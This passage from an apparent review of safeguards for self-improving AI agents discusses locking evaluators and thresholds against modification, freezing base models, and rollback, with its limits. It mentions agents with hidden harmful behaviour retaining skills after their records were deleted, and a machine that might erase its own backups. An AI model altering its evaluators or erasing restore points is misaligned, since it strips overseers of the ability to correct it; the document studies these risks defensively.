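Designers can also limit what the machine may change. Wu and colleagues don't let it change the evaluator or the error budget, and a certificate issued under the old rules can't authorise new rules. Sengupta freezes the underlying language model and allows changes only to a small adapter and the surrounding software. With this design, an agent based on a GPT model solved 34 of 52 programming tasks, compared with 29 for a control version. These were single runs, and Sengupta left out the gate for changes to the surrounding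 software because it took too long, so the result is little evidence of whether that gate works.

The last precaution is a way to revert changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes accepting a change only if the system can undo it, it achieves a minimum gain on unseen tests, and the candidate can't alter the thresholds. Suppose monitoring catches and reverses nine out of ten bad rewrites before they do serious harm. The effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance that 1,000 acceptances go well rises from 37% to 90%.

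Restoring a saved version doesn't undo all the effects of a bad rewrite. Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities missed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a study of agents with hidden harmful behavior, in which the agents kept the skills they had derived from their original records after those records were deleted. The saved copy also has to be stored where the machine can't erase it, since the machine may be able to prove that a backup is wasteful, just as it may for the repeated calculations that guard against hardware faults. And the restored version has the same axioms and searcher that produced the bad rewrite, so it is likely to find that rewrite again unless the designers correct the fault first.
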